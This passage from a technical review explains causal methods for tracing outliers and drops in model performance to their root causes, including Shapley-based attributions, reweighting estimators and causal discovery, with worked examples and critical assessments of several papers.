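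*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses paths instead of redrawing sets. Its method, SIREN, starts from the noise values of the bad case and takes many small, partly random steps towards values that are common in normal data. At each step, it measures how the log-density of the target changes with each noise term, using the equations to trace the effect through the graph. It adds up the results along each path and averages over many paths. SIREN is related to integrated gradients, but it works on noise terms instead of model inputs.

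SIREN still needs a known graph and assumes no hidden common causes, but it can handle curved relationships and noise whose spread depends on a variable's causes. This matters for rivers, where a deviation that would be unusual in dry weather may be normal in a storm. Once its networks are trained, SIREN no longer needs the training data, which helps if the data are private. It can't handle the worked example above, because noise that takes only two values has no gradient.

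Nguyen and colleagues state that SIREN satisfies every Shapley axiom except symmetry, but their proof that the shares add up to the total is doubtful. They treat a multiplier in the formula as a constant, although it differs for each noise term. The sum rule therefore seems to hold for a simpler version of the formula, not the one they use.

In the paper's tests on random graphs of 50 to 100 variables, SIREN averaged a ranking score of 85.0 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for the 2022 Shapley method. In a simulated cloud service with linear equations, SIREN scored 92.1 and the Shapley method 92.2. SIREN's advantage thus appeared where the relationships were curved. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the attribution itself, because the paper describes the Shapley method's equations as linear regressions in one place and as neural networks in another.

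Oesterle and colleagues look for the smallest set of causes that explains an event instead of giving each cause a share. They fix the causes in a set C at their actual values, let the others vary, and compute

E(C) = 1 − ln P(event | C fixed) / ln P(event).

A value of 1 means the set guarantees the event. For the error of 5 in the worked example, N₁ alone gets 0.67, N₂ alone gets 0.33 and the two together get 1, so the smallest full explanation contains both. For an error of at least 4, N₁ is enough. This kind of answer suits systems with backups, where a failure requires several components to break at once. In a simulated cloud application, Oesterle and colleagues report that the accuracy of the 2022 method dropped sharply when more than two faults combined, while their own method still found the right set. The comparison favours their method to some extent, because it counts only an exactly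 correct set as a success, and Shapley shares define a set only after a threshold is applied.

The same idea can identify when something went wrong instead of where. A world model is a program that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can practise without acting in the real environment. Agents trained this way often do worse in the real environment. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues treat each time step as a player. For any set of steps, they replace what happened at those steps with what the world model would have produced, continue the run, and record how the agent's total reward changes. The Shapley values then divide the shortfall in reward among the steps.

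In one test, an agent playing the video game Pong scored 21 in the original game but only 15 when the screen occasionally went black. Just two blackouts caused the drop, and the agent did not lose a point from the first until about 60 steps later. Comparing the images would have flagged all the blackouts equally.

A run of 1,000 steps has far too many sets of steps to test them all. Li and colleagues split the run into halves, compute a value for each half, discard any half whose value is practically zero, and keep splitting the rest. This took 148 simulated runs for the 1,000-step game. Removing the blackouts the method identified restored the full score at every length tested, whereas the researchers' adaptation of SHAP succeeded reliably only for runs of 100 steps. That adaptation replayed the game with new random events instead of the ones that had occurred, which puts it at a disadvantage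 in explaining one particular game. Much of the method's success on long runs comes from the splitting, because the same counterfactual values without it also failed almost completely from 500 steps onwards.

All these experiments compare one simulator with a modified copy of itself, so the method's performance on world models learned by a neural network is still unknown. The search also depends on harmful steps being few and their effects all having the same direction. If one error loses the agent a point and another in the same block wins it a point, the block's value can be close to zero, and the search will discard both errors.

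## Explaining a fall in average performance

A lasting fall in average performance means at least one mechanism has changed. Zhang and colleagues compare a new environment with an old one, usually the source of the training data, and divide the rise in expected loss among the mechanisms of the causal graph.

### Moving one mechanism at a time

A causal graph lets us write the joint distribution of all the variables as a product with one factor for each mechanism. For any coalition S of mechanisms, Zhang and colleagues define a hybrid distribution that takes the factors in S from the new environment and the others from the old one:

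P_S = ∏_{i in S} P_new(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ) × ∏_{i not in S} P_old(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ).

The coalition's value v(S) is the model's expected loss under P_S minus its expected loss in the old environment. The model stays the same throughout, and the Shapley shares add up to the observed rise in loss. A share can be negative because some changes make cases easier to predict.

Suppose X causes Y and the model uses X as its prediction of Y. In the old environment, X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is X plus noise. In the new environment, X has mean 2, and Y is 1.5X plus the same noise. The model's error used to be only the noise, but now it also includes 0.5X, which adds 0.25 E[X²] to the expected squared loss.

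| What has moved | Rise in expected squared loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the distribution of X | 0 |
| Only the relation of Y to X | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Both | 0.25 × (1 + 4) = 1.25 |

The shift in X adds 0 if it comes first and 1.00 if it comes after the change in slope, so its average share is 0.5. The change in slope adds 0.25 if it comes first and 1.25 if it comes second, so its average share is 0.75. The shift in X gets a share even though it would add no error on its own, because larger values of X magnify the error from the wrong slope. Retraining the model to a slope of 1.5 would remove the whole 1.25, even if X stayed shifted.

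An earlier method by Budhathoki, Janzing and others (2021) measures how much each mechanism has changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the noise has variance 1, the shift in X scores 2 and the changed relation only 0.625, which reverses the ranking. These scores would be the same for any model, including one that ignored X, so they show what changed in the world but not what made this model worse.

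Zhang and colleagues also built a baseline from SHAP. It tests which inputs have shifted, averages the absolute SHAP values of those inputs over the new cases, and rescales the averages to match the fall in performance. In the example, X is the only input and it has shifted, so the baseline would attribute the whole 1.25 to X. It can't attribute any of the fall to the mechanism that generates the outcome, or to a variable that the model doesn't receive. If only the slope had changed, it couldn't have attributed the fall to anything. And because it uses absolute values, it can't separate shifts that lowered performance from those that raised it.

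In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome depends on a group variable that is not one of the model's three inputs but can be partly predicted from them. When only the relation between group and outcome changed, Zhang and colleagues' method attributed the whole change in accuracy to that relation. They used 20,000 cases from each environment and supplied the true causal graph.

### Estimating the loss in a world nobody has observed

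Nobody has data from an environment in which only the slope has changed. Zhang and colleagues imitate one by reweighting the old cases. Each case gets the weight

w_S = ∏_{i in S} P_new(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ) / P_old(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ),

so a case that would be three times as common in the hybrid world counts three times in the average loss.

These densities are hard to estimate directly when a variable is an image or a long list of measurements, but the weights require only their ratios, which classifiers can estimate. The analyst pools the old and new cases and trains two classifiers to predict which environment a case came from. The first uses a variable and its direct causes, and the second uses only the causes. The ratio for that variable's mechanism is the first classifier's odds of "new" divided by the second's. The division removes the information about the environment that the causes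 alone provide, which reflects changes upstream. For a variable with no causes in the graph, the divisor is the number of new cases divided by the number of old ones. Zhang and colleagues train the classifiers on three quarters of the data and compute the attributions on the rest.

The method requires overlap, meaning that the old environment could have produced every value that a mechanism generates in the new one. If no training night had more than 50 units of rain, reweighting those nights cannot estimate the loss at 60 units.

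Even when overlap holds, the weights can vary so much that the estimate is imprecise. In the worked example, the weight for the shift in X is e^(2x − 2), which is 0.14 at x = 0, 7.4 at x = 2 and 403 at x = 4. A few old cases with unusually high X therefore dominate the average. The usual rule of thumb divides the number of cases by the mean squared weight, which makes 10,000 old cases equivalent to about 183 equally weighted ones. Zhang and colleagues list the variance of their weights among the method's limitations.

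An analyst can also avoid weights by using regression. To estimate the loss with the old X and the new slope, she would learn from the new data how the expected loss depends on X, and then average that function over the old values of X. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine the two approaches. They study the mean of an outcome, which can be the loss L. For the hybrid just described, the estimate is

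E_old[ g(X) ] + E_new[ a(X) × (L − g(X)) ],

where g is the regression and a(X) = P_old(X) / P_new(X) is the weight. If the regression is right, L − g(X) averages zero at every value of X, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the second term equals the regression's mistake and cancels it.

For instance, suppose the analyst fits a straight line where the true extra loss is the curve 0.25x². The best line on the new data is x − 0.75. Its average over the old X is −0.75, but the extra loss can't be negative. Correct weights add 1.00 to this average and bring it to the true value, 0.25.

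With several mechanisms, either the regression or the weights must be right for each one. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, which carry over to Shapley values. Their estimator, which is part of DoWhy, doesn't need the complete graph, only an order in which causes precede effects. It still needs overlap. Where overlap is missing, the regression has to extrapolate and the weights don't exist.

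### Whether the data can settle the direction of the arrow

Zhang and colleagues require a graph because, as their two cases show, the same rise in loss can be attributed to the mechanism of X or to that of Y, depending on which way the arrow between them points.

A wrong arrow in the causal graph can make one change look like two, as well as misplace the blame. Suppose that X causes Y, with Y equal to X plus noise, and that the mean of X moves from 0 to 2. Both X and the noise have variance 1, and the model predicts 0.5X. The expected squared loss rises by 1. With the correct graph, the distribution of X gets a share of 1 and the relation of Y to X gets 0. An engineer who believes that Y causes X will instead divide the rise between the distribution of Y and the relation of X to Y. Both have changed, since the mean of Y has risen from 0 to 2 and the average X at any given Y has risen by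 1. Moving only the distribution of Y raises the loss by 2.25, moving only the relation of X to Y raises it by 0.25, and moving both raises it by 1. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. These add up to the correct total, so the engineer can't tell from the sum that she is looking for two changes, one of them beneficial, when only one occurred.

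Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where only the relation of Y to X had changed. X received zero attribution under the true graph, but under the reversed graph the attribution was split between both of that graph's mechanisms. They suggest that such an attribution may still be meaningful, only less succinct. This seems to understate the problem, since an engineer who acted on it would start with a mechanism that doesn't exist.

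They also write that one can't in general solve the problem by first learning the causal direction from observational data. This is true of data from a single environment, but a fall in performance involves data from two. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that if X causes Y and either mechanism changes, then both the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y change. So if exactly one mechanism changed, the true direction is the one that explains the data with one change instead of two. This would identify the direction in both of Zhang and colleagues' cases.

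The comparison would not show the direction in the worked example, where the mean of X and the slope both changed, because either direction then requires two changes. This is a severe limit with two variables and two environments. If only one mechanism changed, it gets the whole rise in loss. The rise has to be divided only when both changed, and the comparison then can't show the direction.

Having more environments makes it easier to identify the true causal graph. Suppose X shifted in spring and the slope changed in summer. Winter and spring then differ in one mechanism, as do spring and summer, although two mechanisms change across the three seasons. Perry and colleagues therefore compare environments in pairs, count the changes that each candidate graph implies, and choose the graph with the fewest. They prove that no graph implies fewer changes than the true one, and that with enough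 environments that differ in few mechanisms, the true graph is very likely to be the only one with the minimum.

The proofs assume that the graph is the same in every environment, that no hidden variable influences two measured ones within an environment, and that changes don't cancel by coincidence. The last assumption fails, for example, if X is symmetric around zero and the slope flips from 1 to −1. The distribution of Y then stays the same, so either causal direction needs only one change. In practice, the number of changes counted also depends on statistical tests, and a test that misses a small change can make the wrong direction look simpler.

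### Three studies in hospitals

Zhang and colleagues' main case study uses a database of 200,859 intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. They trained a model on data from four Midwestern hospitals and tested it on data from four Southern ones. The model predicted which patients would die, using vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. They used only 250 Southern cases to imitate early deployment. Earlier work had found little loss of accuracy between regions, so they removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a shift with a known cause.

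The researchers evaluated the model with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival). The score rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. They then added more older patients to the Midwestern data and retrained the model. The Southern score improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the Southern cases, alone or merged with the rest, worked less well because there were so few.

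The attribution led to a useful repair. The agreement between 29.5% and 36.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attribution concerns a fixed model and the repair replaced that model. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the Midwestern benchmark now contained more older patients, who are probably harder to predict. The 10.8% improvement does not have that problem. The researchers knew that age had shifted, but they had no independent figure for how much of the rise the shift should explain.

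A separate model was trained on tumour images from each of the five hospitals and tested on images from the other four. The method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images and little to differences in how pathologists label a given image. That fits earlier findings that models improve when they adapt to unlabelled images from the new hospital. However, the true shares are unknown, and the hospitals' images may overlap too little. If staining makes it easy to tell which hospital an image came from, the classifiers will produce extreme weights.

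In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues extended the approach to models that outline lesions in brain scans. They used scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. The players were image acquisition and annotation. The table gives their average contributions to the fall in the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps the annotator's.

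| Test | Annotation | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one annotator, test on another | 7.4% ± 8.9 | 1.6% ± 7.1 |
| Train on three centres, test on the fourth | 2.6% ± 5.8 | 6.5% ± 9.1 |

The expected mechanism has the larger average both times, but every spread exceeds its average, so a hospital couldn't rely on the ranking for one particular pair of annotators. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the method attributes some of the fall to acquisition in the annotator test because annotators may have outlined different sets of cases. They call for tests on synthetic data with known answers, which would show whether the method can separate the two mechanisms with so few patients.

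### Other ways to divide the same rise

Many teams have no graph beyond the distinction between inputs and outcome. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in loss into a part due to the inputs X and a part due to the relation of Y to X. Because the old and new inputs may overlap poorly, they compare the relation only on a shared input distribution, concentrated on values common in both environments. If p and q are the old and new input densities, the shared density is proportional to pq / (p + q).

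The method then splits the fall in performance across three steps. It moves the inputs from the old distribution to the shared one while keeping the old relation between inputs and outcome, switches to the new relation, and then moves the inputs to the new distribution. In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. A large loss at the first step would mean that Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, so reweighting the training data might help. A large loss at the second step would mean that similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new labels or additional inputs. A large loss at the third step would mean that Maryland has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, which calls for a survey of those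 people.

In the worked example, the three steps account for 0, 0.40 and 0.85 of the fall in performance. The method therefore attributes more of the fall to the inputs than to the relation, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result, although both methods start from the same two distributions. This happens because the shared distribution is centred on X = 1, where the wrong slope causes less error than it does around X = 2, and the method attributes the difference to the inputs. The split is causal only if the inputs cause the outcome. If a disease causes the test results that a model uses, a change in how common the disease is will generally affect both parts of the split.

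In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) aim for more detail without requiring a full graph. They divide the inputs into baseline variables, such as age, and the rest, such as diagnosis codes. They move the baseline variables first, then the other inputs, and finally the relation between the outcome and all the inputs. They give individual variables Shapley scores with confidence intervals within each of the last two steps.

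Defining a shift in only some of the diagnosis codes is hard when nobody knows how the codes influence one another. One can guess a form for the partial shift and compute the resulting change in average loss, but a wrong guess may match the true average change by accident. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the loss rose by 10 among men and 0 among women. A guessed shift that produces a rise of 0 among men and 10 among women gives the same average rise of 5. Feng and colleagues score how well the guess reproduces the pattern across groups, as 1 minus the sum of the squared discrepancies divided by the sum of the squared true changes. Here the score is 1 − 200/100 = −1, which is worse than the score of 0 for assuming no change.

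Their method still makes some causal assumptions. When it evaluates a shift in one set of codes, it treats those codes as upstream of all the others, but it reverses the roles when it evaluates another set, so the assumed orders can't all be true. Conditional SHAP mixes causal directions similarly. The detailed scores also measure variation explained, so they don't show how much loss each variable added.

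Zhou and colleagues change causes before their effects, instead of averaging over all the orders in which the factors could be changed. Suppose that a shop's average price rises from 10 to 12 and its sales fall from 100 units to 90, so revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,080. The usual decomposition attributes (90 − 100) × 12 = −120 to sales volume and 2 × 100 = +200 to price. But price affects sales volume. If data from the old period show that the shop normally sells 80 units at a price of 12, it sold 10 more than expected. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute (90 − 80) × 12 = +120 to volume and the remaining −40 to price, and that amount includes the sales normally lost at the higher price.

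The method now runs on more than 130 metrics. An analysis of one vendor took 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the graph-based method. Zhou and colleagues found that the graph-based method became unreliable with about 30 daily observations, even when the graph was correct.

In their simulations, the new method came closer to the true contributions than Shapley values did whenever both price and demand had changed. But the simulations used the causal order to define the true contributions, so Shapley values were bound to differ. Their objection to causally impossible orders is no stronger here than for independent noise terms, because the pricing mechanism and customers' demand can each change without the other. Changing causes first is a reasonable convention, but others are also consistent with the graph.

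The table applies each rule to the worked example. The last row shows how much the loss falls when we undo one change and leave the other in place. Leest and colleagues call this reduction the repair gain when the undone change is a fault in a data pipeline.

| Rule | Shift in X | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Causes first (Zhou and colleagues; the main split of Feng and colleagues) | 0 | 1.25 |
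| Comparison on shared inputs (Cai and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gain from undoing only this change | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The rules give different results because 1.00 of the 1.25 appears only when both changes are present, and no amount of data can determine how to divide that part between them. The repair gains add up to 2.25, more than the whole rise, because undoing either change removes the joint part. The repair gains are still the most useful row for a team deciding what to fix.

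### From diagnosis to repair

*CausalShift* (2026) describes a system that tries to choose automatically how to adapt a model whose performance has fallen. It grades what the user knows on four levels, from a complete causal graph down to a single high-dimensional dataset with no causal information, and uses causal methods only where that knowledge supports them. It then divides the performance gap into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in how the outcome depends on them, and chooses the adaptation based on that split.

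On a synthetic benchmark, the system reduced the accuracy gap between old and new environments by 19.9 percentage points. On images of digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label, it reduced the gap by 72.5 points. It was only competitive on the tumour images, and it matched ordinary training where the shifts were mild. These figures measure how well the adapted models perform, so they don't show that the diagnosis was correct. A good adaptation method can help even when the system chose it for the wrong reason.

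All the attributions of loss above require outcomes from the new environment. A music service may have to wait weeks to learn which subscribers left, and performance estimates made without those outcomes, by reweighting old cases, can be very inaccurate. Leest and colleagues tested reweighting on a model that predicts lapsed subscriptions, under two kinds of change in its data. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. When users had become less active, reweighting estimated the new score to within 0.01 on average, compared with an error of 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When a failed database join had replaced activity counts with zeros for half the users, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change. Reweighting treated the affected users like people who had stopped listening, who leave much more often.

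Their remedy is to record what the pipeline does, such as whether each join succeeded. They then reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes by blanking the activity counts of the same proportion of users. They account for changes in the population with weights computed only from data that the fault didn't affect. Before any new outcomes arrive, they can run the model on these cases with and without the fault to estimate how much repairing the join would improve performance. The estimate can still miss a change in behaviour that only the affected activity counts would have recorded.

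## When nobody can supply the graph

An engineer who doesn't know which variables influence which can learn a graph from data and use it to attribute the error, as Yokoyama and colleagues do, or choose a method that needs little or no graph. Either way, she relies on assumptions instead of knowledge about the system, and different assumptions can lead her to blame different variables for the same error.

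### What independence tests can settle

Suppose the readings of three sensors, A, B and C, are all correlated, but A and C become independent once we hold B fixed. Three graphs fit this pattern. In A → B → C, A influences C through B. In C → B → A, C influences A through B. In A ← B → C, B is a common cause of both. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and independence tests can't distinguish them, however much data there is.

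The arrangement A → B ← C does look different, because A and C are independent until we hold B fixed. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* describes such colliders as helpful for discovery for this reason. The PC algorithm, which Causal SHAP uses, finds the colliders and then directs any other link for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop. A chain has no colliders, so the algorithm leaves all its links undirected.

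This matters for attribution. Suppose A, B and C are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. One day, A is 3, B is 2.4 and C is 1.92. The table gives each variable's noise that day, in units of the noise's usual standard deviation.

| Graph | Noise of A | Noise of B | Noise of C |
|---|---|---|---|
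| A → B → C | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C → B → A | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.92 |
| A ← B → C | 1.80 | 2.40 | 0 |

A technician would start with A, C or B, depending on the graph. The squares in each row add up to 9 because the data determine how unusual the day was overall, while the graph determines how that total is divided among the variables. An engineer who can't choose a graph can still report the range of each variable's noise. A's noise was at least 1.8 under all three graphs, but B's may have been anything from ordinary to the largest of the three.

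Independence tests also assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Effects that cancel each other out would violate this assumption. In the river model, rain raises the inflow by 1 unit through the soil. If rain also lowered the inflow by 1 unit directly, perhaps because operators upstream held back water in storms, rain and inflow would be uncorrelated, and an algorithm would miss the connection.

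### Finding direction from noise and time

The shape of the noise distribution can reveal a causal direction that independence tests leave open. Let X and N be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y := X + N. If we predict Y from X, the best prediction is X, and the error is N, which is independent of X. If we instead predict X from Y, the best straight-line prediction is Y/2, and the error is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, but −1 or 1 when Y is 0. This error depends on Y, so it can't be the independent noise that a causal model requires, and we can reject Y → X.

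LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, extends this idea to many variables. It assumes straight-line relationships, no loops, no hidden common causes, and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. With bell-curve noise, both directions leave an independent remainder, which is why the three graphs in the table fit equally well. Additive noise models allow curved relationships, and with those the direction can usually be identified even if the noise follows a bell curve. But the noise has to be added to the effect and be independent of the causes, which is doubtful for a river because deviations tend to grow with the flow.

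Time order also helps, and PCMCI uses it by adapting the PC algorithm to time series. For each pair of variables and each time lag, it tests whether the earlier value of one is still related to the later value of the other after holding the direct causes of both constant. Without holding those causes constant, two slowly changing series can look related because each resembles its own past. PCMCI assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and relationships and lags that stay the same over time. Time order can't determine the direction of an arrow between two measurements from the same hour.

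*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on rivers, where the network of channels supplies the true graph. The data include flows at 666 stations in eastern Germany, recorded every 15 minutes for five years. The researchers scored how well each method distinguished real arrows from absent ones in connected groups of five stations. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. PCMCI scored 0.65. A rule that points each arrow from the smaller river to the larger scored 0.75, and a linear test of whether one station's past flow helps to predict another's flow scored 0.80. These scores are probably higher than the methods would get in practice, because the researchers report each method at its best settings, which nobody could choose without knowing the true graph.

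River data violate several of PCMCI's assumptions. Rain falls on many stations at once, which makes it a hidden common cause. Water also travels faster when the river is high, so the lags change. In a region of 42 stations, PCMCI scored 0.69 on a month with almost no rain and 0.60 on the full five years. Engineers are more likely to care about large forecasting errors in wet months.

### Why an exact error node misleads the algorithm

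The prediction and the error are exact functions of other variables, and such functions create independences that the graph doesn't imply. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains the problem with a chain X → Y → Z in which X determines Y. Suppose X is the soil reading, Y is the forecast and Z is the setting of a gate that operators adjust according to the forecast. Once we know the reading, the forecast adds no information about the gate, so the PC algorithm removes the link between forecast and gate. It also removes the link between reading and gate, because the reading adds no information once we know the forecast. This leaves the gate connected to neither variable, although the forecast controls it.

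The error causes a similar problem. In the river model r = Y − 3X₂, so the soil water and the error together determine the inflow exactly. Rain then adds no information about the inflow, and the algorithm deletes the real arrow from rain to inflow. More data can't fix this. *Factored space models* (2024) points out that when one variable determines another, generally no graph matches the independences exactly.

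With many inputs, the exact independence appears only in tests that hold all of them fixed, so an algorithm may never encounter it. However, the inputs can also be nearly redundant with one another. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) predicts near-exact relationships among measurements taken close together, such as neighbouring points on a grid. The dam's 21 soil-water values come from only seven rainfall records, all from around the same catchment.

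Researchers have modified discovery algorithms to detect exact relationships, or removed the determined variables before searching. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), these earlier methods find only a class of equivalent graphs and don't allow for hidden common causes. An engineer who already knows the arrows into the prediction and the error loses nothing by removing the determined variables.

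### Learning a graph that includes the error

Yokoyama and colleagues' method, CD-RCA, learns the causal graph from data, fits an equation with additive noise to each variable, and then applies the redrawing method to the prediction error.

To test a shock of 20 to X₁, which reaches the outcome through X₂, the researchers trained a forecasting model on 10,000 time steps and recorded its errors on 10,000 more. They learned the graph by running a version of PCMCI on 500 resamples of the data and combining the results. They then added the shock to each of 50 new cases. CD-RCA attributed the largest share of the error to X₁. Five other methods almost never did, and most of them chose X₂. These were LIME, a version of integrated gradients, likelihood compensation, a related perturbation method, and a plain z-score (a variable's distance from its average in standard deviations).

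The four feature-attribution methods were bound to struggle, because they measure what matters to the prediction and X₂ is enough to predict the outcome. The z-score is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the model, but its result depends on when it is measured. According to the published equations, the shock moves X₁ by about 42 of its standard deviations and, one step later, moves X₂ by about 40, so X₁ would rank slightly higher if the two peaks were compared. When the outcome reacts, another step later, the disturbance has faded to 27 standard deviations in X₁ and 32 in X₂, so X₂ would rank higher at that moment. Checking z-scores over the previous steps might therefore have identified X₁ without a graph.

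Yokoyama and colleagues used hourly data for the Taisetsu Dam from 2019 to 2022. They trained a LightGBM forecasting model, which is built from decision trees, on the first three years and then explained its five largest errors in 2022. The table lists the three highest-ranked variables for three of the methods, with scores scaled so that the largest is 1.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
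| CD-RCA | Soil water, station 0 (1.000) | Soil water, station 2 (0.369) | Inflow (−0.142) |
| z-score | Soil water, station 0 (1.000) | Soil water, station 2 (0.942) | Soil water, station 1 (0.363) |
| Integrated gradients | Inflow (1.000) | Soil water, station 0 (0.833) | Soil water, station 2 (0.477) |

Stations 0 and 2 lie upstream on the river that feeds the dam. Yokoyama and colleagues suggest that something abrupt happened there, such as unexpectedly heavy rain, and they treat the agreement with geography as evidence for their method. But nobody knows what caused the five errors, so the method's rankings can't be checked against a correct answer. The z-score put the same two variables in the top two places without using a graph, an equation or even the forecasting model. Its only visible disadvantage is that it ranked a station that isn't upstream third. Integrated gradients also picked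 out both stations, but ranked the inflow itself above them.

The result is therefore not evidence that learning the graph helped. Fitting the geography is also a weak test of an explanation of errors. Rain upstream raises the inflow, but the model received the soil water at both stations, and an extreme input causes an error only if the model handles it badly. One could check whether the model was also wrong on earlier nights with similar soil water.

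### Extra arrows do less harm than missing ones

A learned graph is likely to contain mistakes, so Yokoyama and colleagues also tested how much they matter. They took the true graph of a four-variable system, added one, two or three arrows at random without creating a loop, and checked whether the method still traced an outlier in X₄ to a shock in X₁. Accuracy was about 0.66 for a shock of 0.5, 0.85 for 0.7 and 0.99 for 0.9. These figures varied by at most 0.01 with the number of added arrows. They conclude that the method may find the root cause even with a wrong graph, and leave explaining why to future work.

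A theorem in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) largely explains this. It shows that a graph gives the right effect for every single-variable intervention, whatever the data, if and only if it contains all the true arrows. Extra arrows are harmless in principle because fitting the data can give them almost no weight. For example, if X₁ influences X₄ only through X₂, a regression of X₄ on both will give X₁ a coefficient close to zero, and the recovered noise will hardly change. In the paper's five-variable example, adding one arrow makes none of the 20 possible effects wrong, while reversing one makes eight wrong. The usual score for graphs counts incorrect arrows, so it treats the two mistakes as equal.

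Yokoyama and colleagues tested only this safe case. The true arrows are X₁ → X₂, X₃ → X₂ and X₂ → X₄. Four variables form six pairs, so adding three more arrows connects every pair, and the ban on loops ensures that the result still respects the true causal order. With enough normal data, all the altered graphs lead to nearly the same equations as the true one. The accuracy therefore depends on the size of the shock, the only important thing that varied.

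If the arrow from X₁ to X₂ were deleted, X₁ would have no path to X₄. Redrawing X₁'s noise could not then affect X₄, so X₁'s share would be zero and the method would never rank it first, however large the shock. Reversing the arrow would have the same effect. An algorithm that learns a graph from data can make either mistake. Budhathoki and colleagues did delete arrows in larger random graphs, and their method gradually lost its advantage.

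Extra arrows can also cause errors in practice, because the analyst has to estimate a coefficient for each one, and the effect of a small mistake in that estimate grows with the size of the anomaly. If the regression gives a spurious arrow from X₁ a coefficient of 0.02, a shock of 0.9 shifts the recovered noise by only 0.018, but a shock of 20 shifts it by 0.4. The graph tests used only the smaller kind of shock.

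Extra arrows cause a different problem when the analyst compares a normal dataset with an abnormal one and looks for the smallest set of changed mechanisms that could explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues prove that if one graph contains all the arrows of another, any set that explains the difference under the sparser graph also explains it under the denser one. The smallest set under the denser graph is therefore never larger, and may be smaller.

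For example, suppose a pump that wets the soil is off throughout the old data and on throughout the new data. On the day somebody switched it on, somebody else recalibrated a flow meter on another stream. The true graph has one arrow, from pump to soil, and two mechanisms changed, the pump's and the meter's.

| Graph | Smallest set of changed mechanisms |
|---|---|
| No arrows (too sparse) | Pump, soil, meter |
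| Pump → soil (true) | Pump, meter |
| Pump → soil, pump → meter (too dense) | Pump |

If the graph omits the arrow into the soil, it can't explain why the soil became wetter, so the soil's own mechanism seems to have changed. An extra arrow from the pump to the meter means the pump can explain the meter's new readings, and the analysis misses the recalibration. The data can't show that this arrow has no effect because the pump never varied within either dataset, whereas X₁ varied throughout the four-variable test.

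A dense graph can still yield the full set of root causes, which is consistent with the lemma. In a simulation with hidden common causes, Rahman and colleagues' method recovered the exact set of root causes in 84% to 88% of cases with the true graph, 84% after they added 50% more links, and 76% after they deleted half of the links. A graph can also be so sparse that no set of changes explains the data, for instance if it doesn't connect two variables that are plainly correlated on ordinary days. The analyst can then at least tell that the graph is wrong. The lemma doesn't cover reversed arrows, because reversing an arrow removes one arrow and adds another.

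If an engineer is sure of the causal order but unsure whether a particular arrow belongs in the graph, including it usually seems safer, provided the variables have changed enough in normal operation to show whether the arrow matters. This advice doesn't help with an arrow whose direction is unknown.

### Ranking variables by how unusual they are

Without a graph, the simplest approach is to rank variables by outlier score and treat the highest-scoring one as the root cause. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is justified. An outlier is unlikely to become much stronger as it spreads, so a variable with a much lower score is unlikely to have caused a stronger anomaly.

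The method works from a single abnormal case and needs no regressions, which helps because, as Orchard and colleagues point out, regressions are least reliable for the rare values that an anomaly involves. If the graph is known but the equations aren't, they offer another method that searches the graph using the same scores and needs no cut-off for what counts as abnormal.

The guarantees require a single root cause and a polytree, a graph in which at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The polytree is needed because the e^(−d) bound on a rise of d in the score applies to observed values. If X affects Y, the single path between them leaves no room for a common cause, so observing an extreme value of X has the same implications for Y as setting it. The restriction to one root cause is needed because several weak outliers can coincide to produce a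 strong one, as in a run of ten heads. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) states that weak outliers can't be responsible for strong ones, but this holds only when a single outlier is the cause.

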